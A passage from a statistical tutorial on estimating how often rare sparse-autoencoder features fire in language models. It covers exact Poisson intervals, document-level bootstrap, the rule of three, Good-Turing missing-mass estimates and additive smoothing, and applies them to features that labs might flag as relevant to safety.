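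The method fails for a feature that fires once in 5 million tokens. The calibration text has a 37% chance of containing no firings, in which case any sufficiently high threshold fits. If it contains one firing, the threshold ends up just below the feature's highest value in 5 million tokens. The feature will then exceed that threshold roughly once per 5 million tokens in any longer run, even if its BatchTopK rate is several times higher or lower. The single threshold is safer for rare features because setting it doesn't require the feature to fire.

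### Twenty tokens in four documents

Firings come in bursts, as words do. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church split each Associated Press story from 1990 into two halves. The name "Noriega" appeared in 0.8% of second halves overall, but in 71% of those whose first half had mentioned it. How strongly a word repeats depends more on its content than on how common it is, which hardly matters. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, but "Kennedy" reappeared in 27% of second halves after a mention in the first, and "except" in only 5%. If features behave like words, a rare feature for a specific concept will be among the burstiest.

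Ignoring this can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, looked at the name "Matilda" in 409 works of fiction. It occurs 577 times, and male authors use it almost three times as often per million words as female authors. A chi-square test, which treats every word as an independent observation, gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference. But only five texts contain the name, and one has 408 of the 577 uses. A test that treats texts as the observations gives a p-value of 0.78.

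The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of observations in a cluster, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

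Suppose each document is 1,000 tokens long, so the sample has 100,000 documents, and feature A fired five times in each of its four documents. For any one of these firings, A also fired on 4 of the other 999 tokens in the document, so $\rho$ is about $4/999$, or 0.004. Even this small a value gives a design effect of 5, because the formula multiplies it by 999. The 20 firings therefore carry about as much information as 4 independent ones.

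For any rare feature, the formula for the design effect reduces to $\sum c_j^2/\sum c_j$, where $c_j$ is the number of firings in document $j$. If the four documents had 14, 3, 2 and 1 firings, the design effect would be 10.5 and the effective count would be 1.9.

Documents aren't always independent either. Four copies of one news article count as one observation, and four transcripts of an agent attempting the same task count as roughly one. Cutting documents into short contexts, as labs do to run a dictionary, doesn't add independent observations. The dictionary doesn't correct for this dependence. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the BatchTopK objective implicitly treats feature activations on different tokens as independent draws.

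### An interval for a small count

When a sample has many independent chances for an event and each chance is tiny, the number of events $c$ follows a Poisson distribution with some mean $\mu$:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^c}{c!}$$

The mean is the firing rate times the sample size. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* builds an exact 95% interval by asking which means are compatible with the observed count. The lower limit is the mean at which a count of $c$ or more has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the mean at which a count of $c$ or fewer has a probability of 2.5%. Both follow directly from the chi-square distribution:

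$$\mu_{\text{low}}=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2c}\qquad \mu_{\text{high}}=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(c+1)}$$

The first subscript is the percentile and the second is the number of degrees of freedom. When the count is zero, the lower limit is zero.

| Count | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 | 30 |
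| 4 | 1.09 | 10.24 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 12.22 | 30.89 | 2.5 |

Feature A's 20 firings aren't independent, so the lab should base the interval on the count of four documents. This gives 1.1 to 10.2 documents in 100,000, or between one document in 92,000 and one in 9,800. At five firings per document, the token rate is between one in 18 million and one in 2 million. This token interval is still too narrow, because it treats the five firings per document as known. Treating the 20 firings as independent would give an even narrower interval of 12.2 to 30.9 firings per 100 million tokens, or between one in 8.2 million and one in 3.2 million.

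The exact interval is slightly wider than it needs to be. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that it contains the true mean more than 95% of the time, whatever the mean is. The extra width is acceptable for rare features because the usual alternative, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small counts. It gives 0.1 to 7.9 for a count of four, and a negative lower limit for a count of one. Adjusting the standard errors for clustering doesn't solve this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the adjusted errors also give unreliable intervals on small samples, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters.

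### Resampling whole documents

The bootstrap handles uneven bursts without a formula. The lab draws 100,000 documents at random from its 100,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It counts the firings in the new sample, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the counts. The lab must resample whole documents, not tokens. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the same with groups of related test questions, because treating related questions as independent understates the standard error.

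Lijffijt and colleagues compared the chi-square test with a bootstrap over texts. They randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, so that any difference in word frequency was due to chance, and repeated this 500 times for 3,302 words. A valid test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-square test failed this check for 58% of the words, and the bootstrap failed for 3.6%. The words on which the bootstrap failed were infrequent and concentrated in a few texts, as rare features are.

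The bootstrap interval for feature A is too low at the upper end because the bootstrap can only redraw documents that are already in the sample. The middle 95% of resamples contain between one and eight copies in total of the feature's four documents. At five firings per document, this gives a bootstrap interval of 5 to 40 firings, while the exact interval on the document count gives 5.4 to 51. For a feature that never fired, every resample has a count of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. The bootstrap is a good choice for a feature that fires in dozens of documents, but the exact interval on the document count is better for one that fires in only a few.

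### When the count is zero

A feature that never fired still has an upper limit on its rate. If the rate is $r$, the probability of no firings in $N$ independent chances is $(1-r)^N$, which is close to $e^{-rN}$ when $r$ is small. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

$$e^{-rN}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. (The table above gives 3.69 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

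By the rule of three, a feature that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead after 10 million tokens could fire as often as once in 3.3 million tokens, or 300,000 times in a trillion. This limit assumes that firings are independent, and it is higher if they cluster within documents. If documents have 1,000 tokens, the sample had 10,000 documents, and applying the rule to documents gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. A feature that fires five times in each document where it appears could then fire as often as once in 670,000 tokens.

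The same calculation gives the sample needed to see a feature at least once with 95% probability, which is $3/r$. A feature that fires on one in a million tokens requires 3 million tokens, and one that fires on one in 100 million requires 300 million. Similarly, a behavior that occurs in one in a million transcripts requires 3 million transcripts. One firing is seldom enough, though. The blind test described earlier uses four documents, so the lab needs a sample of about $7.75/r$ documents to find at least four with 95% probability, where $r$ is now the share of documents in which the feature fires.

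An upper limit on a firing rate is a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. The effect is extreme in large dictionaries. The largest one in Templeton and colleagues' study had about 22 million dead features, none of which fired in 10 million tokens. If each fired at its upper limit, together they would fire more than six times per token. Applying the rule once to the whole group would make the limit too low, because the group contains only features that happened not to fire. Estimating their combined rate requires a different method, which uses the number of features that fired exactly once.

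### Which text the rate describes

All of these intervals account for sampling error within the kind of text the lab sampled, but not for the difference between that text and the text a monitor will see. Church's data show how large that difference can be. In 1990, the name "Aristide" appeared in the second half of 0.06% of Associated Press stories, or roughly 47 of about 78,000, which gives an exact interval of 0.04% to 0.08%. In 1991, the figure for the same newswire was 0.35%, more than four times the upper limit. A larger sample from 1990 would have narrowed the interval without bringing it any closer to the 1991 figure.

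Pretraining text and agent transcripts probably differ from each other more than two years of news do. Agent transcripts contain less fiction and journalism about concealment and have long runs of code and tool output, so feature A's firing rate on one could be far too high or too low for the other. *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* argues that collections of naturally occurring text don't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language as a whole. An AI company is better placed than a linguist because it can draw a random sample from its own logs. An interval computed from that sample applies to the traffic in those logs, but not necessarily to next year's traffic.

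When traffic is a mixture, it helps to estimate a rate for each kind of text and weight the rates by their shares of tokens. Suppose feature A fires once in 5 million tokens of ordinary conversation and once in 500,000 tokens of coding work. If coding makes up 30% of tokens, the overall rate is

$$0.7\times\frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}+0.3\times\frac{1}{500{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}400{,}000}.$$

If the share of coding rises, the lab can update the overall rate without counting again. If a sample deliberately favors some documents, the lab needs similar weights to estimate the overall rate from it.

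### What to report with a rate

A bare rate of "one in 5 million" hides most of what a reader needs to judge it. For feature A, a usable record might look like this, with the threshold and the recount invented for illustration:

| Item | Entry for feature A |
|---|---|
| Count | 20 tokens |
| Documents | 4 of 100,000, with 5 firings in each |
| Threshold | Activation above 0.5, fixed before reading; 15 tokens in 4 documents remain above 1.0 |
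| Corpus | Random sample of pretraining text, 100 million tokens, copies removed |
| 95% interval | One document in 92,000 to one in 9,800 (exact Poisson, on documents) |

The lab should also keep the four documents, so that someone else can recount the firings at another threshold or notice that two of them contain the same story.

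## Estimating what the sample has not shown: Good-Turing

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the firing rate of one silent feature, but adding these bounds over millions of silent features gives a total too large to be useful. The number of features that fired exactly once gives a much better estimate of the combined rate. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass, and the Good-Turing estimator is the standard way to estimate it.

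The method comes from work that Alan Turing and Irving J. Good did in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center (Favaro and Naulet, 2023, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*). A codebreaker who has seen some of the enemy's cipher keys wants to know how likely the next one is to be new. Good published the method in 1953 as a way to study animal populations and credited Turing with the basic formula.

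### Setting one observation aside

Suppose an ecologist has caught $n$ animals. She sets one aside and asks whether its species appears among the others. It doesn't if the animal is a singleton, the only one of its species in the sample. If she repeats this for every animal, the share that would have been new is the number of singletons divided by $n$. Writing $N_r$ for the number of species seen exactly $r$ times, the estimate of the missing mass is

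$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 1,000 animals include 30 singletons, the next animal has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new species.

The same trick corrects the other counts. When she sets aside an animal whose species she caught $r+1$ times, the rest of the sample contains $r$ of that species. There are $(r+1)N_{r+1}$ such animals, so the next animal belongs to some species seen $r$ times with probability of about $(r+1)N_{r+1}/n$. Dividing by the $N_r$ species in that group gives the average probability per species. This equals $r^*/n$, where

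$$r^*=(r+1)\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}$$

is the corrected count.

Efron and Hastie's textbook *Computer Age Statistical Inference* (2016) gives an example using one year of claims from 9,461 car insurance policyholders. Policyholders correspond to species, and claims correspond to catches. If each person's claim rate stays the same, $r^*$ estimates how many claims someone who made $r$ this year will make next year. The last column uses a smoothing method explained below.

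| Claims this year | Policyholders | Corrected count | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 3.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 3.98 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 4.91 |

The first row is the missing-mass estimate in another form. The 7,840 people who made no claim this year should make about 1,317 claims in total next year, the number of people who made exactly one claim this year. The next few rows also look sensible. For example, someone who made two claims this year was probably unlucky and should expect about half a claim next year.

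Further down, the corrected counts become erratic. A person with five claims should expect six more, but a person with six should expect only 1.75 and the person with seven should expect none. These values come from comparing groups of four, four and one person.

Gale and Sampson published a remedy in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (1995). Where some values of $r$ have no members, as often happens at high counts, they first spread each $N_r$ over the gap around it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of $N_r$ against the logarithm of $r$. If the line has slope $b$, the smoothed corrected count is $r(1+1/r)^{b+1}$. Starting at $r=1$, they keep the raw corrected count as long as it differs from the smoothed one by more than 1.96 standard errors, and use the smoothed count from then on. Finally, they rescale the probabilities of the seen species so that they add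 up to one with the missing mass included.

In the insurance data the slope is about −3.66, and the method switches to the line at two claims. The smoothed counts rise steadily, but they are probably too high toward the bottom of the table. A straight line on these axes suits word counts, which roughly follow a power law, but insurance claims fall off differently. The fitted line predicts about 1,930 people with one claim, far more than the actual 1,317. For the 23 people with four or more claims, the raw formula predicts 2.2 claims each and the smoothed one predicts 2.8. A large dictionary may have tens of thousands of features at each low count, in which case the raw formula needs no smoothing there. Smoothing is essential for a small group of features, and a fitted prior, which the next section covers, is usually better than a straight line.

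### When many features fire on one token

An animal belongs to one species, but a token can have 300 active features. The features' firing probabilities don't add up to one, as species probabilities do, so it isn't obvious that the Good-Turing estimator still works.

Suppose feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. In $N$ tokens, its count is close to a Poisson variable with mean $Np_i$, so it never fires with probability $e^{-Np_i}$ and fires exactly once with probability $Np_ie^{-Np_i}$. The expected number of never-seen features that fire on the next token is therefore

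$$\sum_i p_i e^{-Np_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i Np_i e^{-Np_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N}.$$

This is again the number of singletons divided by the sample size. The calculation does not use the sum of the rates, and it holds even if features tend to fire together, because expected values add even when the variables are dependent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the corresponding formulas for every count $r$, so the corrected counts also apply here.

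Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, reach the same estimator in a model where each observation can show any number of features. Their motivating application is genetics, where each person's genome contains many variants and researchers want to know how many new ones the next genome will contain. As in ecology, the estimate can be found by removing one genome, counting the variants that only it contained, and averaging over all genomes. The result is an expected number of features, not a probability, so it can be greater than one. This matters for pairs of features because 300 active features form 44,850 pairs on a single token, many of which may be new.

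Suppose 50,000 features fired exactly once in the sample of 100 million tokens, and a million never fired. The estimated missing mass is $50{,}000/100{,}000{,}000=0.0005$ per token, so some silent feature or other should fire about once every 2,000 tokens. Averaged over the million silent features, that is one firing per feature every 2 billion tokens. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one firing every 33 million tokens for each silent feature, and these bounds add up to 60 times the estimated missing mass.

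We can infer little from the average about any particular silent feature. If training had broken 800,000 of the million, their true rates would be zero, and the other 200,000 would have to average one firing in 400 million tokens to give the same total of 0.0005.

### A group of safety-relevant features

The derivation treats features one at a time, so it also works for a subset. Suppose a lab has flagged 200 features as relevant to safety, and six of them fired exactly once in the sample. The flagged features that never fired have a combined rate of about 6 in 100 million tokens, or 60,000 firings in a trillion tokens. The standard error of a count of six is about $\sqrt6\approx2.4$, or 40%. An exact 95% Poisson interval for the count runs from 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to 22,000 to 131,000 firings.

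The 60,000 firings could be spread over many features or come almost entirely from one. Their expected number grows in proportion to the amount of text because they come from a fixed set of features, those that did not fire in the sample. The number of different features that will fire is harder to estimate and is discussed below.

The lab has to choose the group without looking at how often its members fired in this sample. This is easy to get wrong because labs usually label features by reading the text on which they fire. If the labels come from the same 100 million tokens, no silent feature has a label, so the flagged group has no missing mass. The lab needs another source for the flags, such as firings on a separate collection of text about concealment, or a comparison of the feature's direction with a trained classifier's.

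### When there are no singletons

If none of the 200 flagged features fired exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit. If features fire independently of one another, the rule applies to the number of singletons in the whole group. The expected missing mass is then at most about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, or 30,000 firings in a trillion tokens for all the silent flagged features together.

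Favaro and Naulet give a more cautious interval for the classical setting with one category per draw. It makes no assumption about the distribution, and it covers the actual missing mass of the sample, whereas $3/N$ limits the average missing mass over repeated samples. The interval is also much wider. With 100 million draws and no singletons, its 95% upper limit is at least $235/N$, although they note that their constants are somewhat pessimistic.

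Ayed and colleagues suggest collecting data until the estimated missing mass falls below a chosen threshold. For a small group of features, this rule can end the search far too early, since a sample without singletons gives an estimate of zero, which meets any threshold. Applying the threshold to the upper limit on the missing mass is safer. To show that the silent flagged features together fire less than once in a billion tokens, a lab would need 3 billion tokens with no singletons.

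### Bursts hide singletons

These estimates treat tokens as independent, but firings come in bursts, which makes the estimated missing mass too low. A feature that fires five times in one document and nowhere else has a count of five, so the formula doesn't treat it as a singleton, even though the sample contains only one burst. If every feature fired in bursts, there would be no singletons and the estimated missing mass would be zero, however many features remained unseen.

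The solution is to set aside whole documents. Suppose the sample has 100,000 documents, and 15 of the 200 flagged features each appeared in exactly one of them. Six of the 15 fired once, and the other nine fired six times each. Dividing 15 by 100,000 gives the expected number of never-seen flagged features in the next document, or about one new feature per 6,700 documents.

To get a rate per token, the lab adds up all firings of the features that appeared in only one document. This gives $6+9\times6=60$ firings in 100 million tokens, or 600,000 in a trillion. Counting token singletons gave 60,000, which is too low by a factor of ten. The token method can never give a higher estimate than the document method, because a feature that fired on only one token also appeared in only one document.

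Duplicate articles hide singletons in the same way, because a feature found only in an article that appears twice seems to appear in two documents.

The lab can check the result by making the estimate from 90% of the documents, then counting how often features that were silent there fire in the other 10%. With a missing mass of 0.0005 per token, 10 million held-out tokens should contain about 5,000 such firings. If they contain 20,000, bursts or duplicates are probably still distorting the estimate. Choosing the held-out documents at random isn't enough if related documents can end up on both sides of the split.

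### How large the error can be

The sampling error has two sources. The number of singletons varies by chance, and so does the missing mass, which depends on which features happened to stay silent. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived the mean squared error for the classical setting, and Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, simplified it to

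$$\frac1n\left[\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[N_2]}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}\right)\right]$$

plus terms of order $1/n^2$. If many features can fire on one token and they do so independently of each other, a similar calculation gives a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{N}.$$

With 50,000 singletons and 20,000 features seen twice, the standard error is 0.000003 per token, or 0.6% of the estimate. With six singletons and three features seen twice, it is 58% of the estimate, so the 40% given earlier was too low. The error is even larger when features tend to fire together.

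The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than these figures. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the largest mean squared error over all distributions is between about $0.608/n$ and $0.618/n$, and Skorski later proved that the lower figure is exact to the digits shown. The error is largest when there are about $1.17n$ equally likely categories. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least about $0.25/n$, so no other estimator could reduce the worst-case error by more than a factor of about 2.4.

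For 100 million draws, $0.608/n$ corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00008. This error is small compared with a missing mass of 10%, but it is 1,300 times the flagged group's 6 in 100 million.

The guarantee for features is weaker still. Ayed and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error grows in proportion to $W$, the average number of features active per token, with an upper bound of about $2W/n$. With $W=300$ and 100 million tokens, this allows a typical error of 0.0024, nearly five times the estimated missing mass of 0.0005. The bound is this large because it covers the case where all 300 active features come from a huge pool of rare ones. In a real dictionary, common features make up most of the 300 and contribute nothing to the missing mass. The standard error calculated from the singletons is therefore more useful, as long as the lab also allows for bursts.

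### Why no estimator always works

A guarantee on absolute error is also weak because the missing mass approaches zero as the sample grows, so even an estimator that always returns zero eventually has a tiny absolute error. Relative error matters more for rare behaviors, since one firing in a million tokens requires very different precautions from one in a billion.

Good-Turing can fail on this measure. Suppose each category is half as likely as the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected number of singletons stays at about 1.4, however large the sample. The estimate keeps jumping between zero and a few times $1/n$, and more data never makes it more accurate relative to the shrinking missing mass.

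Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that every other estimator has the same weakness. Their proof modifies the halving distribution by keeping the first category at 1/2 and splitting each later one into two parts, with a quarter of its probability in one part and three quarters in the other. Either part may come first.

Consider a sample that contains every category up to the first part of some pair, and nothing beyond it. The missing mass consists of the second part of that pair and all the later pairs. It is 7/5 as large when the second part is the big one as when it is the small one. The sample can look exactly the same in both cases, so any estimator must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the probability of such a sample stays above a fixed minimum at a series of ever larger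 sample sizes. By choosing the less favorable order for each pair in turn, they construct a single distribution on which the given estimator keeps failing.

They guarantee only a tiny failure, a relative error above 0.01% with probability above 0.01%. Favaro and Naulet prove a stronger result for a fixed sample size. For any estimator and any relative error below 100%, some distribution makes the estimator exceed that error with probability as close to one as desired. In a flagged group without singletons, for example, the silent features might fire once in a billion tokens or once in a quadrillion, and a sample of 100 million tokens would nearly always look the same either way.

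These results allow any distribution, so useful estimates are still possible under narrower assumptions. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to shrink by a constant factor, one can estimate that factor from the data and use it to calculate the missing mass. In the classical setting, Good-Turing needs a weaker condition. Its relative error vanishes if the expected number of singletons grows without limit, which happens when the distribution has a heavy tail, with many rare categories. A second paper by Ayed and colleagues, *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019), extends both the negative and the positive results to observations with many features. No estimator works for every set of rates, but the number of singletons divided by the sample size works when the rates have a tail similar to a power law.

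Firing rates in the Gemma Scope dictionaries fall roughly as a power of rank, which is encouraging, but that pattern describes only features that fired often enough to measure. A dictionary is finite, so its singletons must eventually run out. A lab can count the singletons in 25, 50 and 100 million tokens. If the count rises steadily, the estimate is in the range where the method works well. If it stays around six, more text will lower the estimated missing mass, but the relative error will remain at 40% or more.

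### New features in a larger sample

The missing mass describes the next token. A lab planning a larger run may also want to know how many features will fire for the first time. Good and Toulmin answered this in 1956. If the additional text is $t$ times as long as the original sample, the expected number of new features is

$$U(t)=N_1t-N_2t^2+N_3t^3-\cdots$$

The formula follows from the Poisson model. A feature with expected count $\lambda$ in the original sample has probability $e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-t\lambda})$ of not firing there but firing in the additional text. Expanding the second factor in powers of $t$ and summing over features gives the series, with the observed $N_r$ in place of their expected values.

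Suppose 250,000 features have fired, of which 50,000 fired once, 20,000 twice, 12,000 three times and 8,400 four times. For another 10 million tokens, $t$ is 0.1, and the series gives $5{,}000-200+12-1\approx4{,}800$ new features. For another billion tokens, $t$ is 10, and the first three terms are 500,000, −2 million and 12 million. The terms grow at first, and small random errors in the later counts make the estimate useless. The plain series is reliable only up to about $t=1$, which doubles the sample.

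Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu extended the Good-Toulmin estimator to larger additional samples in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species* (2016). Their method cuts off the series at a random point and averages over the possible cuts, which gives later terms less and less weight. They proved that it works for additional samples up to roughly $\log n$ times the original, and that no estimator can go much further for all distributions. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18, so a sample of that size supports predictions for one or two billion tokens. A trillion tokens is far beyond that range, at 10,000 times the original sample.

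Looking further ahead requires an assumption about the tail. If it follows a power law, Ben-Hamou and colleagues estimate the tail's exponent as $\hat\alpha=N_1/K$, where $K$ is the number of features that have fired. The number of new features after doubling the sample is then

$$\frac{2^{\hat\alpha}-1}{\hat\alpha}\,N_1.$$

In the example, $\hat\alpha$ is 0.2 and the formula gives about 37,000 new features. Replacing 2 with 10,000 extends the formula to a trillion tokens and gives 1.3 million new features. But the dictionary has only a million silent features left, so the power law must stop holding somewhere before a trillion tokens, and the sample does not show where.

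### Connections that seem unused

This kind of estimate matters even more for pairs of features, because nearly all pairs have a joint count of zero. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to infer how a model works in general from the connections between its features. They calculated virtual weights, which measure the direct connection from one feature to another using only the weights of the model and the dictionary. Some strong connections made no sense, and the researchers suspected interference, meaning accidental connections that arise because millions of features share a much smaller space.

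To see how common this was, they took 1,000 features involved in addition problems in a small 18-layer model. They checked every connection into or out of these features and called it unused if the two features it joins never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

Most of the weakest connections were unused, as expected. Strong negative connections were often unused too, but this is hard to interpret because the source feature may be suppressing its target, which would keep the two from firing together. It is more telling that a significant share of very large positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused. Ameisen and colleagues took this as a sign of interference but not proof, since their sample might have missed the tokens where these connections matter.

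Their caution was justified because, by the rule of three, an unused pair could still fire together as often as once in 50 million tokens, or 20,000 times in a trillion.

Later work shows that strong connections can be useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer model small enough to check against its entire training text, which rules out missing tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in that text, so the connection could only make the model's predictions worse. This confirms that interference exists, but it doesn't show how many of the larger model's unused connections are interference.

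A singleton count would help answer that. Suppose the analysis covers 10,000 very large positive connections, of which 4,000 are unused and 300 join features that fired together exactly once. The unused pairs should together account for about 300 joint firings per 150 million tokens. In a trillion tokens, that is 2 million joint firings, or an average of 500 per unused pair, so many of these connections may be used in text that the sample didn't include. If only three pairs had fired together exactly once, the average would be five, and interference would be a much better explanation for most of the unused connections.

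Ameisen and colleagues already group connections by weight and report the share used in each group. Also reporting the number of singleton pairs in each group would allow a separate estimate for each range of weights.

Using the square root of the number of singletons would underestimate the error, because one strange passage can create thousands of singleton pairs. A token with 100 active features has 4,950 active pairs. The lab should count the documents the singletons come from, and trust the estimate only if there are many documents. Here too, a pair that fires together several times in one document should count as seen once.

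Even a perfect estimate would give only the combined rate of the unseen pairs, not the rate of any one of them. A pair that joins concealment to disabling a permission check gets the same average as an accidental pair in the same group. Dividing the pairs into narrower groups, for instance by how often each feature fires alone, makes the averages more specific but leaves fewer singletons in each group. If the lab split the 4,000 unused pairs and the 300 singletons evenly among 40 groups, each would have 100 unused pairs and seven or eight singletons, and the error would be back to nearly 40% at best.

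## Correcting small counts: additive smoothing and shrinkage

Good-Turing gives every silent feature the same average rate. That is enough to estimate their combined rate, but a lab that wants to compare features or plan monitoring for a particular one needs a separate estimate for each. The simplest way to avoid estimates of zero is additive smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. A better method is shrinkage, which uses all the counts to determine how far to adjust each one, although it can hide the unusual features that a safety team is looking for.

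### Adding a constant to every count

Additive smoothing adds the same pseudo-count $k$ to every count. If each observation belongs to one of $s$ categories, Gale and Sampson give the estimate for a category seen $r$ times in $N$ observations as

$$\frac{r+k}{N+sk}.$$

Additive smoothing adds $k$ to the count of each category. A feature has two categories, firing and not firing, so $n$ firings in $N$ tokens give an estimated rate of $(n+k)/(N+2k)$. Laplace's rule sets $k=1$, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator sets $k=\tfrac12$.

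Each pseudo-count corresponds to a prior, meaning a belief about the rate before any data. Suppose this belief about a rate $p$ is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Observing $n$ firings in $N$ tokens multiplies the density by $p^n(1-p)^{N-n}$. The result is another beta distribution, with mean

$$\frac{a+n}{a+b+N}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as $a+b$ extra tokens on which the feature fired $a$ times. Laplace's rule is the case $a=b=1$, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Adding a half is the case $a=b=\tfrac12$, the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often describe as uninformative.

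Both priors are badly wrong for a dictionary because they put the average firing rate at one half. In the last section's example, with 250,000 features that fired and a million that didn't, they imply that 625,000 features are active on an average token, when the true number would be around 300. With 100 million tokens of data, adding half a count hardly matters for feature A, whose count goes from 20 to 20.5. But adding half a count for each of the million silent features implies 0.005 firings per token in total, ten times the Good-Turing estimate of 0.0005.

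A smaller constant doesn't solve the problem, as the Good-Turing corrected counts for this example show:

| Firings | Features | Corrected count | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

Additive smoothing that adds 0.05 to every count would give the right total for the silent features, but it would also raise the counts of the features that fired, which need to be lowered.

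### The evidence from language modeling

Researchers who built early language models from word counts had the same problem, since most possible word pairs never appear in any sample. Gale and Church tested adding one to every count on real text in 1994. Gale and Sampson report that the resulting estimates for items in the sample were always much less accurate than the raw frequencies, and sometimes wrong by a factor of several thousand. Word probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the estimates for unseen words lowers the estimates for seen ones. In an example from Lascarides, a word follows a certain pair 10 times out of 100. With a vocabulary of about 17,000 words, adding one cuts its estimated probability from 0.1 to 0.0006.

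Firing rates don't have to add up to one, so this dilution doesn't affect feature A's own rate. Another failure is more relevant. Gale and Church, in *Poor Estimates of Context are Worse than None*, tested a spelling corrector that chose between two candidate words. Without looking at context, it agreed with human judges in 86.9% of 329 cases. They then added estimates of how often each candidate occurs next to the neighboring words:

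| Context estimate | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| Raw frequencies | 55.3% |
| Half added to every count | 81.5% |
| Half added, rescaled to sum to one | 88.1% |
| Good-Turing | 89.7% |

Only Good-Turing gave a statistically significant improvement. Adding a half to both counts gave a candidate that never appeared in the training text, such as "cress", a probability of $(0+\tfrac12)/(0+\tfrac12)=1$ for any neighboring word. The same calculation would give a feature that never fired a probability of 1 of firing alongside any other feature.

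*An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) compared the main methods across several collections of text and many sample sizes. It found that additive smoothing performs "rather poorly". A method built on Good-Turing did well on large counts, while Kneser–Ney smoothing was best on small ones. Kneser–Ney subtracts a constant from every nonzero count, which is consistent with the table of corrected counts. "Francisco" is a common word, but it appears almost only after "San", so its frequency overstates the chance of seeing it after some new word. Kneser–Ney instead uses the number of different words it follows. Similarly, the number of documents in which a feature fires predicts whether it will appear in a new document better than its total number of firings does.

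### Learning the prior from all the counts

Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame show that additive smoothing is a weighted average of the raw frequencies and a uniform distribution. It is therefore a kind of shrinkage in which the analyst chooses the target and the weight in advance, whereas empirical Bayes methods estimate both from the data.

The usual model for counts is the gamma-Poisson model. Each feature has its own firing rate $r$, and these rates follow a gamma distribution, with density proportional to $r^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta r}$ and mean $\alpha/\beta$. Given its rate, a feature's count in $N$ tokens is Poisson with mean $Nr$. After $n$ firings, the distribution of $r$ is again a gamma, with $\alpha+n$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+N$ in place of $\beta$. Its mean is

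$$\frac{\alpha+n}{\beta+N}=\frac{N}{\beta+N}\cdot\frac{n}{N}+\frac{\beta}{\beta+N}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

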